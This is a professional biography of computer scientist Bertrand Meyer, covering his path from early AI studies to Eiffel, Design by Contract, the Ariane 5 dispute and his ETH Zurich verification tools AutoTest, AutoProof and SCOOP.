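# Bertrand Meyer: a professional biography, from Eiffel and Design by Contract to his writing on AI programming

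## Education and early career, to 1985

Bertrand Meyer is a French computer scientist who designed the programming language Eiffel and the method called Design by Contract, in which programmers write into each part of a program what it requires and what it guarantees. Since 2022 he has also written about what AI can and cannot do for programmers. He spent most of his career on the problem of how to know that a program does what it should, which also comes up repeatedly in the debate about AI-written code.

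### Training, and a start in AI

*Bertrand Meyer*, a profile by the consulting firm Analysis Group, lists engineer's degrees from the École Polytechnique and the École Nationale Supérieure des Télécommunications, master's-level degrees in computer science from Stanford University and Université Paris VI, and a degree in Russian language and literature from the Sorbonne. It also lists a doctorate from Université Henri Poincaré, the later name of the Université de Nancy I. Meyer earned the doctorate last, defending his thesis on 9 September 1985. *Etapes sur le chemin du génie logiciel* ("Stages on the road to software engineering") consists of a long introduction and twenty-one of his texts from the previous ten years. An interviewer for Communications of the ACM later placed the Nancy degree before his years in industry, but the date on the thesis's title page rules that out.

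Meyer came to computing through AI. In the acknowledgements of the thesis, he credits Jean-Claude Simon's teaching of pattern recognition (getting machines to classify sounds or images) in 1971–72 with making him a computer scientist. He had earlier been unable to follow a Fortran course, he recalls in InformIT's *Interview with Programming Expert Bertrand Meyer*, but got past this difficulty during an internship where he had little to do and an Olivetti minicomputer with a clear manual. For an advanced degree, he wrote a program that separated the phonemes, the units of sound, in continuous speech. Soon afterwards he came across the manual of Algol 60, a compact language for expressing algorithms, and decided that programming was "a scientific topic of its own".

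Meyer's teachers at Stanford included Donald Knuth, Robert Floyd and John McCarthy. McCarthy had developed the AI language Lisp at MIT and, according to *SAIL Away* (Earnest, 1995), started Stanford's AI project when he arrived there in 1962. In 1974 Meyer worked at the resulting laboratory with SAIL, the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Language, which a 1972 report in the HOPL catalogue of programming languages describes as an Algol-based language for AI. *Some contributions*, Meyer's undated essay on his own priority claims, singles out a feature of SAIL that was convenient for programmers but had little to do with AI. A programmer could save a piece of data to a file, together with everything it referred to directly or indirectly, and load the whole structure again at the next session.

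In a 2026 interview, *AI for Smarties*, Meyer says that he entered computer science through AI, first in France and then at Stanford, and "left it for software engineering". He gives no reason. He adds that the techniques people then expected to work did not, but he says this to explain his surprise on coming back to the field decades later, so it is weak evidence of his motive in 1974. His account to InformIT suggests that he was drawn to software engineering more than he was disappointed with AI. In it he mentions Algol, Knuth's and Floyd's classes, and the writings of Edsger Dijkstra and Tony Hoare on how to program methodically.

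### Électricité de France

Academia Europaea's *Bertrand Meyer* lists him at Électricité de France (EDF), the national power company, from 1974 to 1983, first as a research engineer and then as head of software support. He came back from Stanford in October 1974 to work at one of Europe's largest scientific computing centres, where engineers programmed mostly in Fortran. According to the thesis, his head of department suggested that he look a little more closely at structured programming, the discipline of Dijkstra and Hoare in which one builds a program together with the reasons it is correct. Meyer went further than that. From 1976 he and a small team, the Atelier Logiciel or "software workshop", ran courses, built tools and brought in compilers and libraries from outside.

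Meyer told InformIT that industry was "a bit of a shock", but he soon found that "competence and understanding were not all on one side". According to the thesis, many of his colleagues regarded programming as a chore, which forced him to examine how the theorists' methods worked in practice. He and his team also spent nearly ten years trying to teach modern methods to people who had to write Fortran, and he concluded that a bad language limits what good method can achieve, however disciplined the programmer. When EDF ordered a Cray-1 supercomputer, the manufacturer warned in its documentation that programs which were too modular or structured would not run well on it. Meyer and his colleague Alain Bossavit still worked out how to program the machine systematically.

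During those years, Meyer observed that the official purpose of a large industrial program kept changing, while the main kinds of data it handled stayed much the same. This observation shaped his later work.

### Simula: objects, classes, inheritance

The Norwegians Ole-Johan Dahl and Kristen Nygaard designed Simula 67 for simulations, but it turned out to suit programming in general. Meyer says that he came across the language while at Stanford and knew "the same minute" that this was the only sensible way to program. Meyer (2000), in *Publication list*, lists a 1979 article on Simula and a 1980 paper, for a Simula summer school in Oslo, on two systems that he and Gérard Brisson had written with it.

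An object is a bundle of data in a running program, together with the operations that apply to it. For example, a circle on a screen has a centre and a radius, and can be moved or rotated. A class is the text that describes all objects of one kind. The programmer writes the class "circle" once, and the program creates as many circles as it needs. Inheritance lets the programmer define a class as an extension of another. "Circle" and "polygon" can both inherit the features common to all figures from a class "figure", and each adds its own. The programmer can also declare in "figure" that all figures can be rotated, without specifying how. Each inheriting class then supplies its own method, and the running program applies the one that fits the object.

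In the thesis Meyer calls the resulting change of outlook a Copernican reversal. Programmers usually divided a program by its functions, splitting the main task into smaller ones. He wanted to divide it by its kinds of data and attach each function to one of them, since the data outlast the tasks. Inheritance addresses a second problem, which is that programmers keep writing code that is almost the same as code they or someone else wrote before. He compares them to the painter Edvard Munch, who kept returning to a few subjects with small changes. In 1985 he asked why everybody did not program with objects. Part of the answer is in the same pages. Few people had access to a suitable language, and students who found the principles obvious went back to their old habits when they had to apply them.

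### Specifications and assertions

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do, as distinct from how it does it. An assertion is a condition that must be true at a given point in the program's execution. Floyd and Hoare showed in the 1960s how to reason with assertions, and the usual notation is

{P} A {Q}

which means: if P is true before the instruction or program A runs, and A finishes, then Q is true afterwards. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. Take

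{x ≥ 5} x := x + 3 {x ≥ 8}

where the middle part adds 3 to the number x. The formula is correct, because any number that is at least 5 becomes at least 8. With x ≥ 9 on the right it would be wrong, and x = 5 shows it. Nobody has to run the program to find this out, and the argument covers every possible starting value at once, where a test covers one.

Dijkstra reversed the method, using assertions to construct a program instead of checking a finished one. Meyer demonstrates this in his thesis with binary search, which finds a value in a sorted table by repeatedly looking in the middle and discarding half of what remains. He prints four short versions that look reasonable but are wrong. The first runs forever when it looks for 2 in a table that holds 1 and 2. The second reports that 1 is absent from a table that contains only 1.

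He then derives a fifth version that uses two markers in the table. Every element up to the left marker must be at most the value sought, and every element beyond the right marker must be greater. This condition is a loop invariant. It holds at the start, when the markers are at the two ends, and each step must preserve it while bringing the markers closer together. When they meet, the invariant determines where the value must be if it is in the table. As Meyer notes, the reader must still check that the gap shrinks at every step, because careless rounding at the midpoint would bring back the endless loop.

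He wrote that the approach had not led to any revolutionary algorithms and that its clearest use so far was in teaching. Researchers could by then prove programs of some tens of thousands of instructions correct, but with considerable effort.

### Abstract data types

His first publication on specification was about data. In 1974 Barbara Liskov and Stephen Zilles had proposed abstract data types, which define a kind of data by the operations available on it and hide how the machine stores it. The blog post *Programming with Abstract Data Types* (2016) credits their paper with nearly all the core features of a modern object-oriented language except inheritance. Liskov and Zilles described the operations in programming terms and left open how to specify them mathematically.

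A queue, in which whatever came first leaves first, is a good case. Let "new" be an empty queue, put(q, x) the queue q with x added at the back, item(q) the element at the front, and remove(q) what is left once the front element has gone. In the form now usual, the axioms are:

- new is empty, and put(q, x) is never empty.
- item(put(q, x)) is x if q is empty, and otherwise item(q).
- remove(put(q, x)) is new if q is empty, and otherwise put(remove(q), x).

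Both item and remove have the precondition that the queue is not empty. Adding 7 and then 4 to an empty queue leaves 7 at the front by the second axiom, because the queue was not empty when 4 was added. By the third axiom, removing the front element then leaves a queue containing only 4. The axioms are enough to answer every such question without referring to computer memory. For a stack, where the last element added is the first removed, the second and third axioms are simpler: item(put(s, x)) is always x, and remove(put(s, x)) is always s.

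Meyer's 1976 paper, *Description des structures de données*, appeared in French in EDF's research bulletin. It opens with the example of a textbook that introduced queues through one memory layout, although the book's first algorithm to use queues had to join two of them, which that layout does badly. Meyer proposed describing data at three levels: a functional specification, which gives only the operations and their properties; a "logical description", which is an explicit but still abstract mathematical model; and a physical representation, which is the arrangement in memory. An English version followed, *A Three-Level Approach to the Description of Data Structures, and Notational Framework* (Meyer, 1980).

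At a workshop in June 1977 a colleague, B. Robinet, objected that nobody could know whether such specifications described anything at all. This was a reasonable objection, since a list of axioms may contradict itself. Meyer replied that a specification is meant to describe, not construct, and that one could leave the problem aside at that stage. His paper already contained a better defence, which was that a logical description satisfying the axioms proves they are consistent.

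John Guttag was developing much the same approach in his doctoral thesis in North America. Meyer says that he knew only the Liskov and Zilles paper when he wrote his own, and that he and Guttag gave almost identical talks at a French workshop in 1977. Meyer's paper and its date are beyond dispute, but the claim that he worked independently rests on his own account, which he had already given in his 1985 thesis. He says Guttag went further with the mathematics, and he thinks his own article, published in French in a company bulletin, had little direct influence.

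### Z and Jean-Raymond Abrial

Meyer moved on from data structures to the specification of whole systems, where he followed Jean-Raymond Abrial. *In memory of Jean-Raymond Abrial* (Bowen, 2025) credits Abrial, who died in May 2025, with originating two major formal methods, the Z notation and the B-Method. Z uses set theory and logic to specify what a system must do. Meyer wrote in his thesis that nobody had influenced his work since 1977 more than Abrial, who sat on the jury.

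The 1977 version of Z had two layers. Z0 was for writing specifications with sets, relations and functions, and Z1 was close to a programming language. Rules translated Z0 into Z1. For example, the statement "every element of this finite set has the property" became a loop through the elements. Meyer and Claude Baudoin described this version in about fifteen pages of their textbook *Méthodes de Programmation* (1978). In a note reproduced on a blog about Abrial, under the title *the first ever published description of the Z specification language anywhere* (2025), Meyer makes the claim in that title with the proviso "as far as I know". Bowen and Habrias (2025), in *A note on Jean-Raymond Abrial*, also say that the early Z first reached the public through "Meyer Baudoin".

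Abrial and Stephen Schuman then redesigned the language, after the catalogue of translation rules had grown too long to manage. Abrial, Schuman and Meyer published the new version in English in 1980 as "A Specification Language". In lecture slides at the Collège de France, Abrial listed that paper as the publication of Z. *Jean-Raymond Abrial* (2026), a short outline of his career, gives Meyer's affiliation on the paper as EDF. Meyer attributes the design to Abrial. His own documented part was to explain Z, teach it and co-write the first English account. Researchers at Oxford later reworked the notation heavily, and Z spread mainly through them.

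Meyer then developed his own specification method, M, which had more features for describing software and relied less on bare mathematics. Hoare, by then at Oxford, told him that the method was not free of "formal clutter".

### Santa Barbara

At the end of 1983 Meyer went to the University of California, Santa Barbara, as a visiting associate professor. He taught data structures and algorithms, and he says in Redgate's *Bertrand Meyer* that he could hardly do so without talking about program correctness. The students had to use C, a language he thought absurd for the purpose, so he wrote each algorithm first in his own notation, with preconditions and postconditions, and then translated it into C. Part of that notation came from an English version of *Méthodes de Programmation* that he kept rewriting and never finished.

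By the time of his thesis, Meyer had concluded that software was not reliable enough and too hard to change, and that programmers started from scratch too often. He believed the remedies were technical. Barry Boehm, the leading authority on software costs, attributed more than half of the difficulties to management. Meyer acknowledged that anyone who had watched a project could see why, but he considered bad management more a symptom than a cause.

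He also considered whether AI might be the remedy. Expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists, were in fashion, and some people hoped that "intelligent" programming assistants would solve the main problems of software engineering. Meyer noted a few experiments but no conclusive full-scale trial. He did credit AI researchers with building comfortable programming environments long before industry took an interest. Meyer himself had just set up a small company to sell a program editor. To write it, he was defining a language, provisionally named Ilse, with Simula's classes, inheritance from several classes at once, and a place in the program text for assertions.

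## Eiffel, Design by Contract and the book, 1985 to 2001

### From a program editor to a language

Meyer and his colleagues founded Interactive Software Engineering (now Eiffel Software) in Santa Barbara in 1985, after a Japanese firm became interested in the program editor, he told Communications of the ACM. According to *Eiffel*, an undated timeline of the language, Meyer and another Frenchman, Jean-Marc Nerson, looked for an existing language in which to write the editor but found none that satisfied them. Meyer told Redgate that he regarded C++ as a stepping stone at best, and Smalltalk as too far removed from delivering software. So he wrote down his own notation, "without thinking about it too much". He began with a set of basic library classes because he wanted reusable code.

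According to the timeline, the first compiler dates from April 1986 and the first deliveries to customers from December. In October, the company showed Eiffel at the first OOPSLA conference on object-oriented programming, in Portland. Meyer had treated the language as an in-house tool until then, but at the conference he found that ideas he thought obvious were new to others, and he refocused the company on Eiffel. He named the language after Gustave Eiffel, who built his tower on time and within budget from a few simple patterns, repeated and varied.

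Eiffel combined Simula's classes and inheritance with genericity, which lets a programmer write a class such as LIST [G] once and use it for lists of numbers or lists of accounts. Ada had genericity but no inheritance. Meyer acknowledges that one other language at the same conference, Trellis-Owl, had both. Eiffel also allowed a class to inherit from several others. Its compiler prepared tables in advance, so that finding the right version of an operation took the same time however large the class hierarchy was. Many people had thought multiple inheritance would make programs slow, because every call would have to search the hierarchy. The company also copied the feature Meyer had liked in SAIL, the ability to save a piece of data together with everything it refers to.

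IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering rejected the first paper on Eiffel. One reviewer objected to garbage collection, in which the system reclaims the memory of objects that the program can no longer reach. Another predicted that inheritance would prove "a terrible idea". Meyer is the only source for these reviews. Robert Glass, the founding editor of the Journal of Systems and Software, later published the paper. The objection to garbage collection was common at the time, when C programmers managed memory by hand, but Java and C# later adopted both garbage collection and inheritance.

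### A contract, step by step

Design by Contract is easiest to see in a small class. This one describes bank accounts and leaves out the operation for deposits:

```
class ACCOUNT
feature
    balance: INTEGER

    withdraw (amount: INTEGER)
        require
            amount > 0
            amount <= balance
        do
            balance := balance - amount
        ensure
            balance = old balance - amount
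        end
invariant
    balance >= 0
end
```

The conditions after "require" are the precondition, which the caller must satisfy. The condition after "ensure" is the postcondition, which the operation guarantees, and "old balance" means the balance before the call. The class invariant comes last and applies to every account whenever other code can use it. Meyer compares this to a purchase, in which each side's obligations are the other's benefits. Here the caller must not ask for more than the balance, so the programmer writing the class does not have to handle that case.

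Suppose an account holds 100 and another part of the program tries to withdraw 150. The precondition is false, so the mistake is in the calling code. Now suppose the caller asks for 30, but the code in the class has a plus sign where it should have a minus. The balance becomes 130 when the postcondition requires 70, so the mistake is in the class.

A withdrawal that satisfies the other conditions cannot make the balance negative, but the invariant still matters when someone extends the class. A programmer might add an operation that deducts a monthly fee of 5, with no precondition and a postcondition that the balance has fallen by 5. On an account holding 3, the operation leaves a balance of –2. The postcondition is true, so only the invariant exposes the mistake, which is again in the class.

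In the notation of Floyd and Hoare, the author of the class has to establish

{invariant and precondition} body {invariant and postcondition}

for each operation. For "withdraw" the argument takes one line: if amount is at most balance, then balance – amount is at least 0. A new account must satisfy the invariant too, and it does, because Eiffel sets integers to 0 at the start.

Programmers can use contracts without proving that a program is correct. With a compiler option switched on, the program checks the conditions as it runs and raises an exception, an interruption of normal execution, as soon as one is false, so the programmer knows which condition failed and where to look. A check covers only the run in which it happens, so it is weaker than a proof. The checks also slow the program, and a team may switch them off in the finished product. The contracts are still useful as documentation,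 and an Eiffel tool can extract them from a class without the code. In a 2003 interview with Bill Venners, Meyer drew a similar distinction between a test, which checks one case, and a contract, which describes all of them. He added that most conditions people write are simple, for example that a number is positive.

Contracts also led Meyer to a stricter account of exceptions. He complains that earlier writers described them as cases outside the "normal" ones without defining "normal". With a contract, an operation succeeds if its postcondition and the invariant are true when it ends, and otherwise it fails. When something goes wrong, such as a full disk, Eiffel allows two responses. The operation can fix the problem and try again under the same contract, or it can restore the invariant, give up and raise an exception in its caller, which then has the same choice. It may not return as if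 it had succeeded. Meyer described this in a 1987 paper, "Disciplined Exceptions", which ECOOP, the European conference on object-oriented programming, rejected.

### Contracts and inheritance

A variable declared as ACCOUNT may refer, while the program runs, to an object of any class that inherits from ACCOUNT. The calling code can rely only on the contract of ACCOUNT. Meyer therefore requires a subclass to keep or weaken each precondition, keep or strengthen each postcondition, and maintain the invariant.

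For example, a subclass could accept withdrawals of zero, which weakens the precondition, and record each withdrawal in a statement, which strengthens the postcondition. Existing calls would still work. A savings account with a limit of 500 per withdrawal breaks the rule, because a call to withdraw 800 from a balance of 1,000 satisfies the precondition of ACCOUNT but fails. An account with an overdraft has a weaker precondition, as the rule allows, but its balance can go below zero, which violates the invariant. The designer would have to put both kinds of account under a more general class whose invariant does not rule out negative balances.

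Meyer credits assertions to Floyd, Hoare and Dijkstra, notes that Hoare had mentioned the class invariant in 1972, and names two research languages, Alphard and Euclid, that had built assertions in. He claims that the rule for inheritance was new, as was the combination of contracts with exceptions, documentation and testing in one method and one working language. Robert Dewar, an advocate of Ada, found the capitalized name "a little pretentious" and saw no new concept in Design by Contract. The second criticism is fair for the general idea of a precise interface, which engineers had long used, but he overlooks the inheritance rule.

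### *Object-Oriented Software Construction*

Meyer set all this out in *Object-Oriented Software Construction* (1988), whose larger subject was reuse. He had already argued in a 1987 article that reuse requires working from the bottom up, by combining general components into programs, whereas most textbooks recommended starting from a program's main task and working down. The theory came from abstract data types, since a class is in effect an abstract data type with an implementation.

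Meyer's open-closed principle addresses a difficulty with reusable components. Other programmers can rely on a module only if it is "closed", meaning that it stays as it is. But needs change, so the module should also be "open" to extension. Without inheritance, a programmer who needs a variant must either edit the module and risk breaking the programs that use it, or copy it and maintain two versions. With inheritance, the programmer writes a new class that contains only the differences. A drawing program that works with the class "figure" can then handle ellipses even though its programmers never thought of them.

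The book also describes a way to implement "undo". Each command is an object with one operation to carry it out and one to reverse it, and the program keeps a list of past commands. The technique later became well known as the command pattern through *Design Patterns* (1995), which did not cite Meyer's book for it.

By April 2000, Meyer's publication list included translations of the first edition into seven languages. In a post to the Ada newsgroup, *Critique of Ariane 5 paper (finally!)*, Heaney (1997) said the book had changed his "whole way of thinking about programming". The second edition, published in 1997, has more than 1,200 pages and uses Eiffel notation throughout, but the language's name appears only at the end.

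### The substitution principle

The Liskov substitution principle says that objects of a subclass must be able to stand in for objects of the parent class. Meyer says that his 1988 book already contained the essentials of this idea, and that he should get more of the credit.

Barbara Liskov presented the idea in a keynote at OOPSLA in October 1987. In the printed version, *Data Abstraction and Hierarchy* (Liskov, 1987), she wrote that "something like" this property was needed: S is a subtype of T if for every object of S there is an object of T such that no program written for T behaves differently when the S object replaces the T object. She cited a forthcoming thesis by Gary Leavens for this property. Liskov (2013) restated the principle in a lecture and dated it to the paper's May 1988 reprint.

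Meyer first points to passages in his book where he says that a variable of type A may refer to objects of A's descendants. This is the weaker part of his case, because Simula already worked that way and Liskov's point was that matching types are not enough. A stack and a queue can have operations with the same names and argument types, and a program written for one will still go wrong if given the other.

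The record supports his second argument, which concerns the rule on preconditions and postconditions. Liskov's paper has no such rule. In a 1996 newsgroup discussion, James McKim named a 1987 paper by Meyer as the earliest he knew of that gave the rule in its accepted form. McKim was sympathetic to Meyer's approach and later co-wrote a book on Design by Contract. But Liskov and Wing also acknowledged, in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (1994), that Meyer's book used rules similar to theirs.

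Meyer also objects that Liskov's original definition is impossible to satisfy, because two types whose objects behave identically are the same type. This goes too far, since a subtype in her sense can have extra operations that programs written for the supertype never call. But he is right that the definition does not suit a class like "figure", which has no objects of its own and whose descendants rotate in different ways. Such a class needs a specification to compare each descendant with. Liskov wrote in 1987 that the supertype's specification should state the required behavior, but she gave no rules for checking it.

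In their 1994 paper, Liskov and Wing also identified a gap in Meyer's version. Their condition can be illustrated with a set that allows elements to be added but never removed. An ordinary set has the same operations plus deletion. Meyer's rules for preconditions and postconditions permit the ordinary set as a subtype of the first, because the shared operations match. But if two programs share an ordinary set and one deletes an element, the other can fail if it relies on elements staying in the set. Liskov and Wing therefore added a condition on how objects may change over time.

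Eiffel departed from the principle in one respect, by allowing a subclass to narrow the type of an argument. Meyer mentions this in a note as a difference of views. Narrowing the type amounts to strengthening the precondition. If "animal" has an operation to eat any food and "cow" accepts only grass, a caller may correctly offer meat to an animal and have the call fail because the animal is a cow. Meyer has a good claim to the contract rules, but the general principle and the later treatment of change over time belong to Liskov and her colleagues.

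### The Ariane 5 dispute

Meyer (1992) introduced Design by Contract to readers of the magazine *Computer* and cautioned that its techniques were not infallible. He was bolder in a 1997 interview, promising "software that works the first time around" for hardly any extra effort (*Bertrand Meyer interview in Software Development*, excerpted on the site of his company, Eiffel Software). That year he also applied the method to a famous accident.

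On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost about 40 seconds after takeoff, at a reported cost of half a billion dollars. Its engineers had reused the inertial reference system, which tracks the rocket's position and motion, from Ariane 4. One calculation in it served no purpose after takeoff but kept running. The software converted the result, called the horizontal bias, to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The horizontal bias could not get that large on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster, so the conversion failed and the navigation computers shut down. The engineers had protected four of seven such variables but left this one unprotected to save computing time, after an analysis that was correct for Ariane 4.

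Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called this a reuse error. The limit on the horizontal bias appeared in an obscure document but not in the code. In Eiffel, they wrote, the conversion would have carried the precondition

horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias

and to the question whether this would have prevented the crash they answered "probably yes". They doubted that the checks would have stayed on during flight, for lack of computing time. Tests might have caught the error, but they relied mainly on the reviewers, who would have compared every call with its precondition. They also rejected the view that the failure was one of management, much as Meyer had disagreed with Boehm in his thesis. Tom DeMarco, co-author of the management book *Peopleware*, wrote to the magazine in support.

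Ken Garlington, who had worked on flight-control software for military aircraft since 1984, replied at length in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997). He pointed out that the proposed precondition was wrong. It applied to an integer, but the failure occurred while the software was converting a floating-point number to an integer, before it could have evaluated the condition. The precondition also set no lower limit, although a large negative number would have caused the same failure.

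Garlington's more important objection was that reviewers would have lacked the information to see that Ariane 5 violated the precondition. They needed its trajectory, which the project partners had jointly agreed to leave out of the system's requirements. For the same reason, tests would not have triggered the check. A realistic test of the whole system, however, would have exposed the fault without any contracts, and simulations after the accident did reproduce it. He also said that contracts have drawbacks in this kind of software. Checks change a program's timing, for example, so a team that tests with them on and flies with them off is not testing the program it flies.

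Meyer did not answer these points in detail, writing on the newsgroup on 11 August 1997 that he had little to add to the original article. His co-author, Jézéquel, conceded that Design by Contract was neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent the crash, and said the article was only meant to draw attention to the idea. He did consider it necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it. Yet in a post that Garlington quoted that August, Meyer had called Design by Contract "a necessary condition" for avoiding more such failures.

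Meyer (2000) put the claim more carefully in *Interresting thread in comp.lang.eiffel*. He wrote that Eiffel alone would not have prevented the error, but that Eiffel users routinely check every call against its contract, which would most likely have caught it. David Gillon replied in the same thread that the managers had reused a complete piece of equipment on the assumption that its conditions of use still held, so they might have skipped that check too. Another participant said that a demonstration program from Meyer's own company had crashed his computer after about three mouse clicks. Meyer accepted the criticism and said that selling software at least kept him honest, because a slightly flawed paper cannot crash the way a program can.

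The official inquiry, which Garlington quotes in his notes, partly supports both sides. It found that the specification should have declared the system's limits, and that doing so would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. This was Meyer's central point. But the engineers could have declared the limits in any language or in an ordinary document, and someone who knew the trajectory would still have had to read the declaration, so the evidence shows only that Design by Contract might have prevented the failure.

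### Adoption, influence and honors

Eiffel found some committed users. Meyer's favorite example in 1997 was CALFP Bank. According to Eiffel Software, the bank ran its whole operation on 700,000 lines of Eiffel, written by a group in which two thirds were traders, economists and other non-programmers. But C++ became the dominant object-oriented language. Meyer told Redgate that C++'s designers had made a clever move by letting companies adopt object-oriented programming while keeping their C code and C programmers. Eiffel required a cleaner break with C and came from a small firm with no large corporation behind it, and Meyer admitted that it was harder to explain and sell.

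Many of Eiffel's ideas reached programmers through other languages. Meyer recalls that in the early 1990s, visitors brought friends to the company's conference booth to laugh at a poster advertising genericity with inheritance. C++, Java and C# all later combined the two. It is hard to say how much of this was due to Eiffel, because programmers already knew genericity from Ada. Eiffel's influence is clearer for contracts. According to the IEEE Computer Society's profile of Meyer, Design by Contract influenced extensions to Java, C#, the modeling language UML and Microsoft's .NET. Ada, whose advocates had argued with Meyer over Ariane, added preconditions and postconditions in its 2012 version, and C++ did so in its 2026 version. Most programmers who write contracts today therefore use languages other than Eiffel, usually ones in which contracts are an optional later addition.

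The same profile lists a 1998 Jolt Award for *Object-Oriented Software Construction*. The IEEE Computer Society gave Meyer its Harlan D. Mills Award for 2009, citing his work on object-oriented development and reuse, and his success in bringing formal methods into both. He has also received the Association for Computing Machinery's Software System Award and the Dahl-Nygaard Prize for object technology, named after the two designers of Simula.

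## ETH Zurich and Schaffhausen, 2001 to 2026

In October 2001 Meyer stopped running his company and became a professor at ETH Zurich, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology. He succeeded Niklaus Wirth, the designer of the Pascal language, under the new title of Professor of Software Engineering, and held the position until 31 January 2016. During those years his group made contracts, which Meyer had designed to help programmers think, usable by tools that test programs and prove them correct.

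### The chair and the company

The group had up to 20 members at a time. Meyer (2017), in *Fourteen years of software engineering at ETH Zurich*, counts 23 completed doctoral theses and more than 8 million Swiss francs in grants. ETH gave him five research positions at the start, and he filled them all with doctoral students. He soon saw that this was a mistake, because the students also needed experienced researchers to supervise them. Jean-Raymond Abrial came as a guest professor from 2004 to 2006 to start the Rodin project, which developed Event-B, a rigorous method for constructing programs. Meyer headed the computer science department during the same two years.

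Meyer's entry at Academia Europaea, which he last edited in December 2024, lists him as president and chief executive of Eiffel Software until 2001 and as its chief architect since then. Other biographies call him chief technology officer. The entry settles his own role but doesn't name his successor as chief executive, and accounts differ on who held that post after 2001.

In 2005 Meyer presented one of the changes to Eiffel that he is proudest of. A variable may refer to no object, a state that Eiffel calls void and most languages call null, and a program that tries to use the missing object crashes. Meyer adapted an idea from a Microsoft research language so that the Eiffel compiler accepts a call only if it can establish that there is an object to receive it. Alexander Kogtenkov, an engineer at Eiffel Software, later gave a machine-checked proof of this guarantee in his ETH thesis. Meyer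 says that Eiffel is still the only production language to offer the guarantee in full, but this is doubtful, since Rust has no null references outside code marked as unsafe.

### AutoTest

A machine can easily choose random inputs for testing a program, but it normally cannot tell whether the results are right, so a programmer has to write down the expected ones. AutoTest, which began with an idea by Xavier Rousselot of Eiffel Software, uses contracts to check the results instead.

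For example, AutoTest can test the bank account class from the previous section by creating an account and calling its operations with many different arguments. If a call breaks a precondition, such as an attempt to withdraw –5, AutoTest discards the test because it chose an invalid argument. If a postcondition or invariant is false, it reports a bug in the class. It would find the faulty monthly fee at once, because a new account holds 0 and the fee takes it to –5. Testers don't have to work out the correct balance in advance.

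The tool can only detect violations of contracts the programmer wrote. Choosing inputs at random is also wasteful when a precondition is hard to satisfy. Several doctoral students worked on improvements. Ilinca Ciupa developed a more selective form of random testing, and Andreas Leitner found a way to turn failures into tests. Yi Wei and Yu Pei later worked on correcting the bugs automatically.

Meyer acknowledges that Korat, a tool from MIT, generated tests automatically before AutoTest did. He claims that AutoTest was the first such tool to use Design by Contract and the first to be part of a production programming environment. The claim about Design by Contract is too strong, because Korat also used preconditions to choose inputs and postconditions to judge results. But Java had no built-in contracts, so Korat's users had to supply these conditions separately, while Eiffel programmers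 had usually written them already.

### AutoProof and EiffelBase 2

Since tests cannot cover every case, the group also built AutoProof, a formal verification tool for proving mathematically that a program meets its specification.

The programmer writes a class with its contracts and runs AutoProof, which translates the class into Boogie, a language that Microsoft Research designed for program provers. The Boogie tool then derives logical formulas that, if all valid, show that the class satisfies its contracts. Z3, another Microsoft program, tries to prove them. If Z3 fails, AutoProof reports which condition remains unproved. The code may be wrong, or it may be right and the prover may need a hint, such as a loop invariant, which the programmer adds to the text before trying again. *The AutoProof Verifier* (2015), a paper on the tool's use by non-experts, calls this approach "auto-active",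 because the proof is automatic but the programmer guides it through annotations.

According to *Usability of AutoProof* (2016), the tool also checks that loops and recursive calls end, that no call uses a void reference and that no integer grows too large for the machine. The last check catches mistakes that are easy to miss. Suppose the account class has an operation "deposit" that adds a positive amount to the balance, with the postcondition that the balance has risen by that amount. This is correct in ordinary arithmetic, but a 32-bit integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, so a deposit that should take the balance past that limit gives the wrong balance. AutoProof would reject the operation until the programmer added a precondition that keeps the new balance within the limit. The Ariane 5 software failed because of a limit of this kind.

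Proving that code meets its contract guarantees little if the contract is weak, as everyday contracts often are. A programmer might specify only that adding an element to a list increases its length by one. An operation that also overwrote all the earlier elements would satisfy this. The group therefore used model-based contracts, which describe an object in terms of a mathematical one. A list is described as a sequence, and the postcondition says that the new sequence is the old one with the new element at the end, so every earlier element must still be in its place. Such contracts are close to the "logical description" in Meyer's 1976 paper on data structures, but a tool could now check the code against them.

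The main trial of AutoProof was EiffelBase 2, a library of data structures such as lists, sets and tables. Nadia Polikarpova designed and verified it with Julian Tschannen and Carlo Furia, and Meyer says that his own part was smaller. The three reported that the library had 135 public operations in about 8,400 lines of code. AutoProof took an average of 0.2 seconds per operation, so most of the effort went into writing the specification, which needed about 1.4 lines for each line of code.

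Meyer believes that this was the first full verification of a production-quality reusable library. *AutoProof* (2015) makes the narrower claim that it was the first done entirely with an auto-active tool. Data structures suit the method unusually well because mathematics already has exact descriptions of sequences and sets, but not of something like a payroll system.

The same paper lists other limits. AutoProof treated floating-point numbers, which computers round, as exact real numbers. It could therefore prove that 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3, which is false on most computers. It also handled text strings imprecisely and left out concurrent programs.

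### SCOOP

In a concurrent program, several activities run at the same time, which causes problems for both contracts and provers. Suppose an account holds 100 and two parts of a program each try to withdraw 80. Both check the precondition and find it true before either subtracts. The balance ends at –60, although each caller had met its obligation when it checked. Programmers call such unprotected access to shared data a data race. It is hard to find by testing because the result depends on timing and may be correct in a thousand runs before it goes wrong.

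In 1993 Meyer had proposed a remedy, later named SCOOP, which is now a standard part of Eiffel. Every object belongs to one "processor", a single line of execution, and only that processor may carry out operations on it. An operation that uses objects belonging to other processors must take those objects as arguments, and the system reserves them before the operation starts. Preconditions on such objects also change meaning, so that if one is false, the caller waits for it to become true. In the example, the first caller reserves the account, withdraws 80 and releases it. The second caller then waits until somebody has deposited at least 60.

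In SCOOP, Meyer's model for concurrent programming, an activity that waits for a condition will wait forever if no other activity makes it true. Two activities can also block each other when each holds an object that the other needs. SCOOP prevents data races but not these deadlocks, and reserving objects takes time. The European Research Council gave Meyer 2.5 million euros for a project called "Concurrency Made Easy", which ran from 2012 to 2017. Several of his doctoral students worked on SCOOP's exact meaning, speed and verification.

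### How programmers use contracts

All these tools depend on programmers writing contracts, so the group also studied whether they do. *Contracts in Practice* (Estler, Furia and colleagues, 2012) examined the histories of 21 projects in Eiffel, C# and Java that used contracts. The 7,700 revisions contained more than 260 million lines of code, an average of about 34,000 per revision, with the same code counted again in each revision.

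In most of the projects, more than 33 percent of the program elements had contracts, and the share tended to stay stable over time. Programmers had no strong preference among preconditions, postconditions and class invariants. They changed contracts much less often than the code that implements them.

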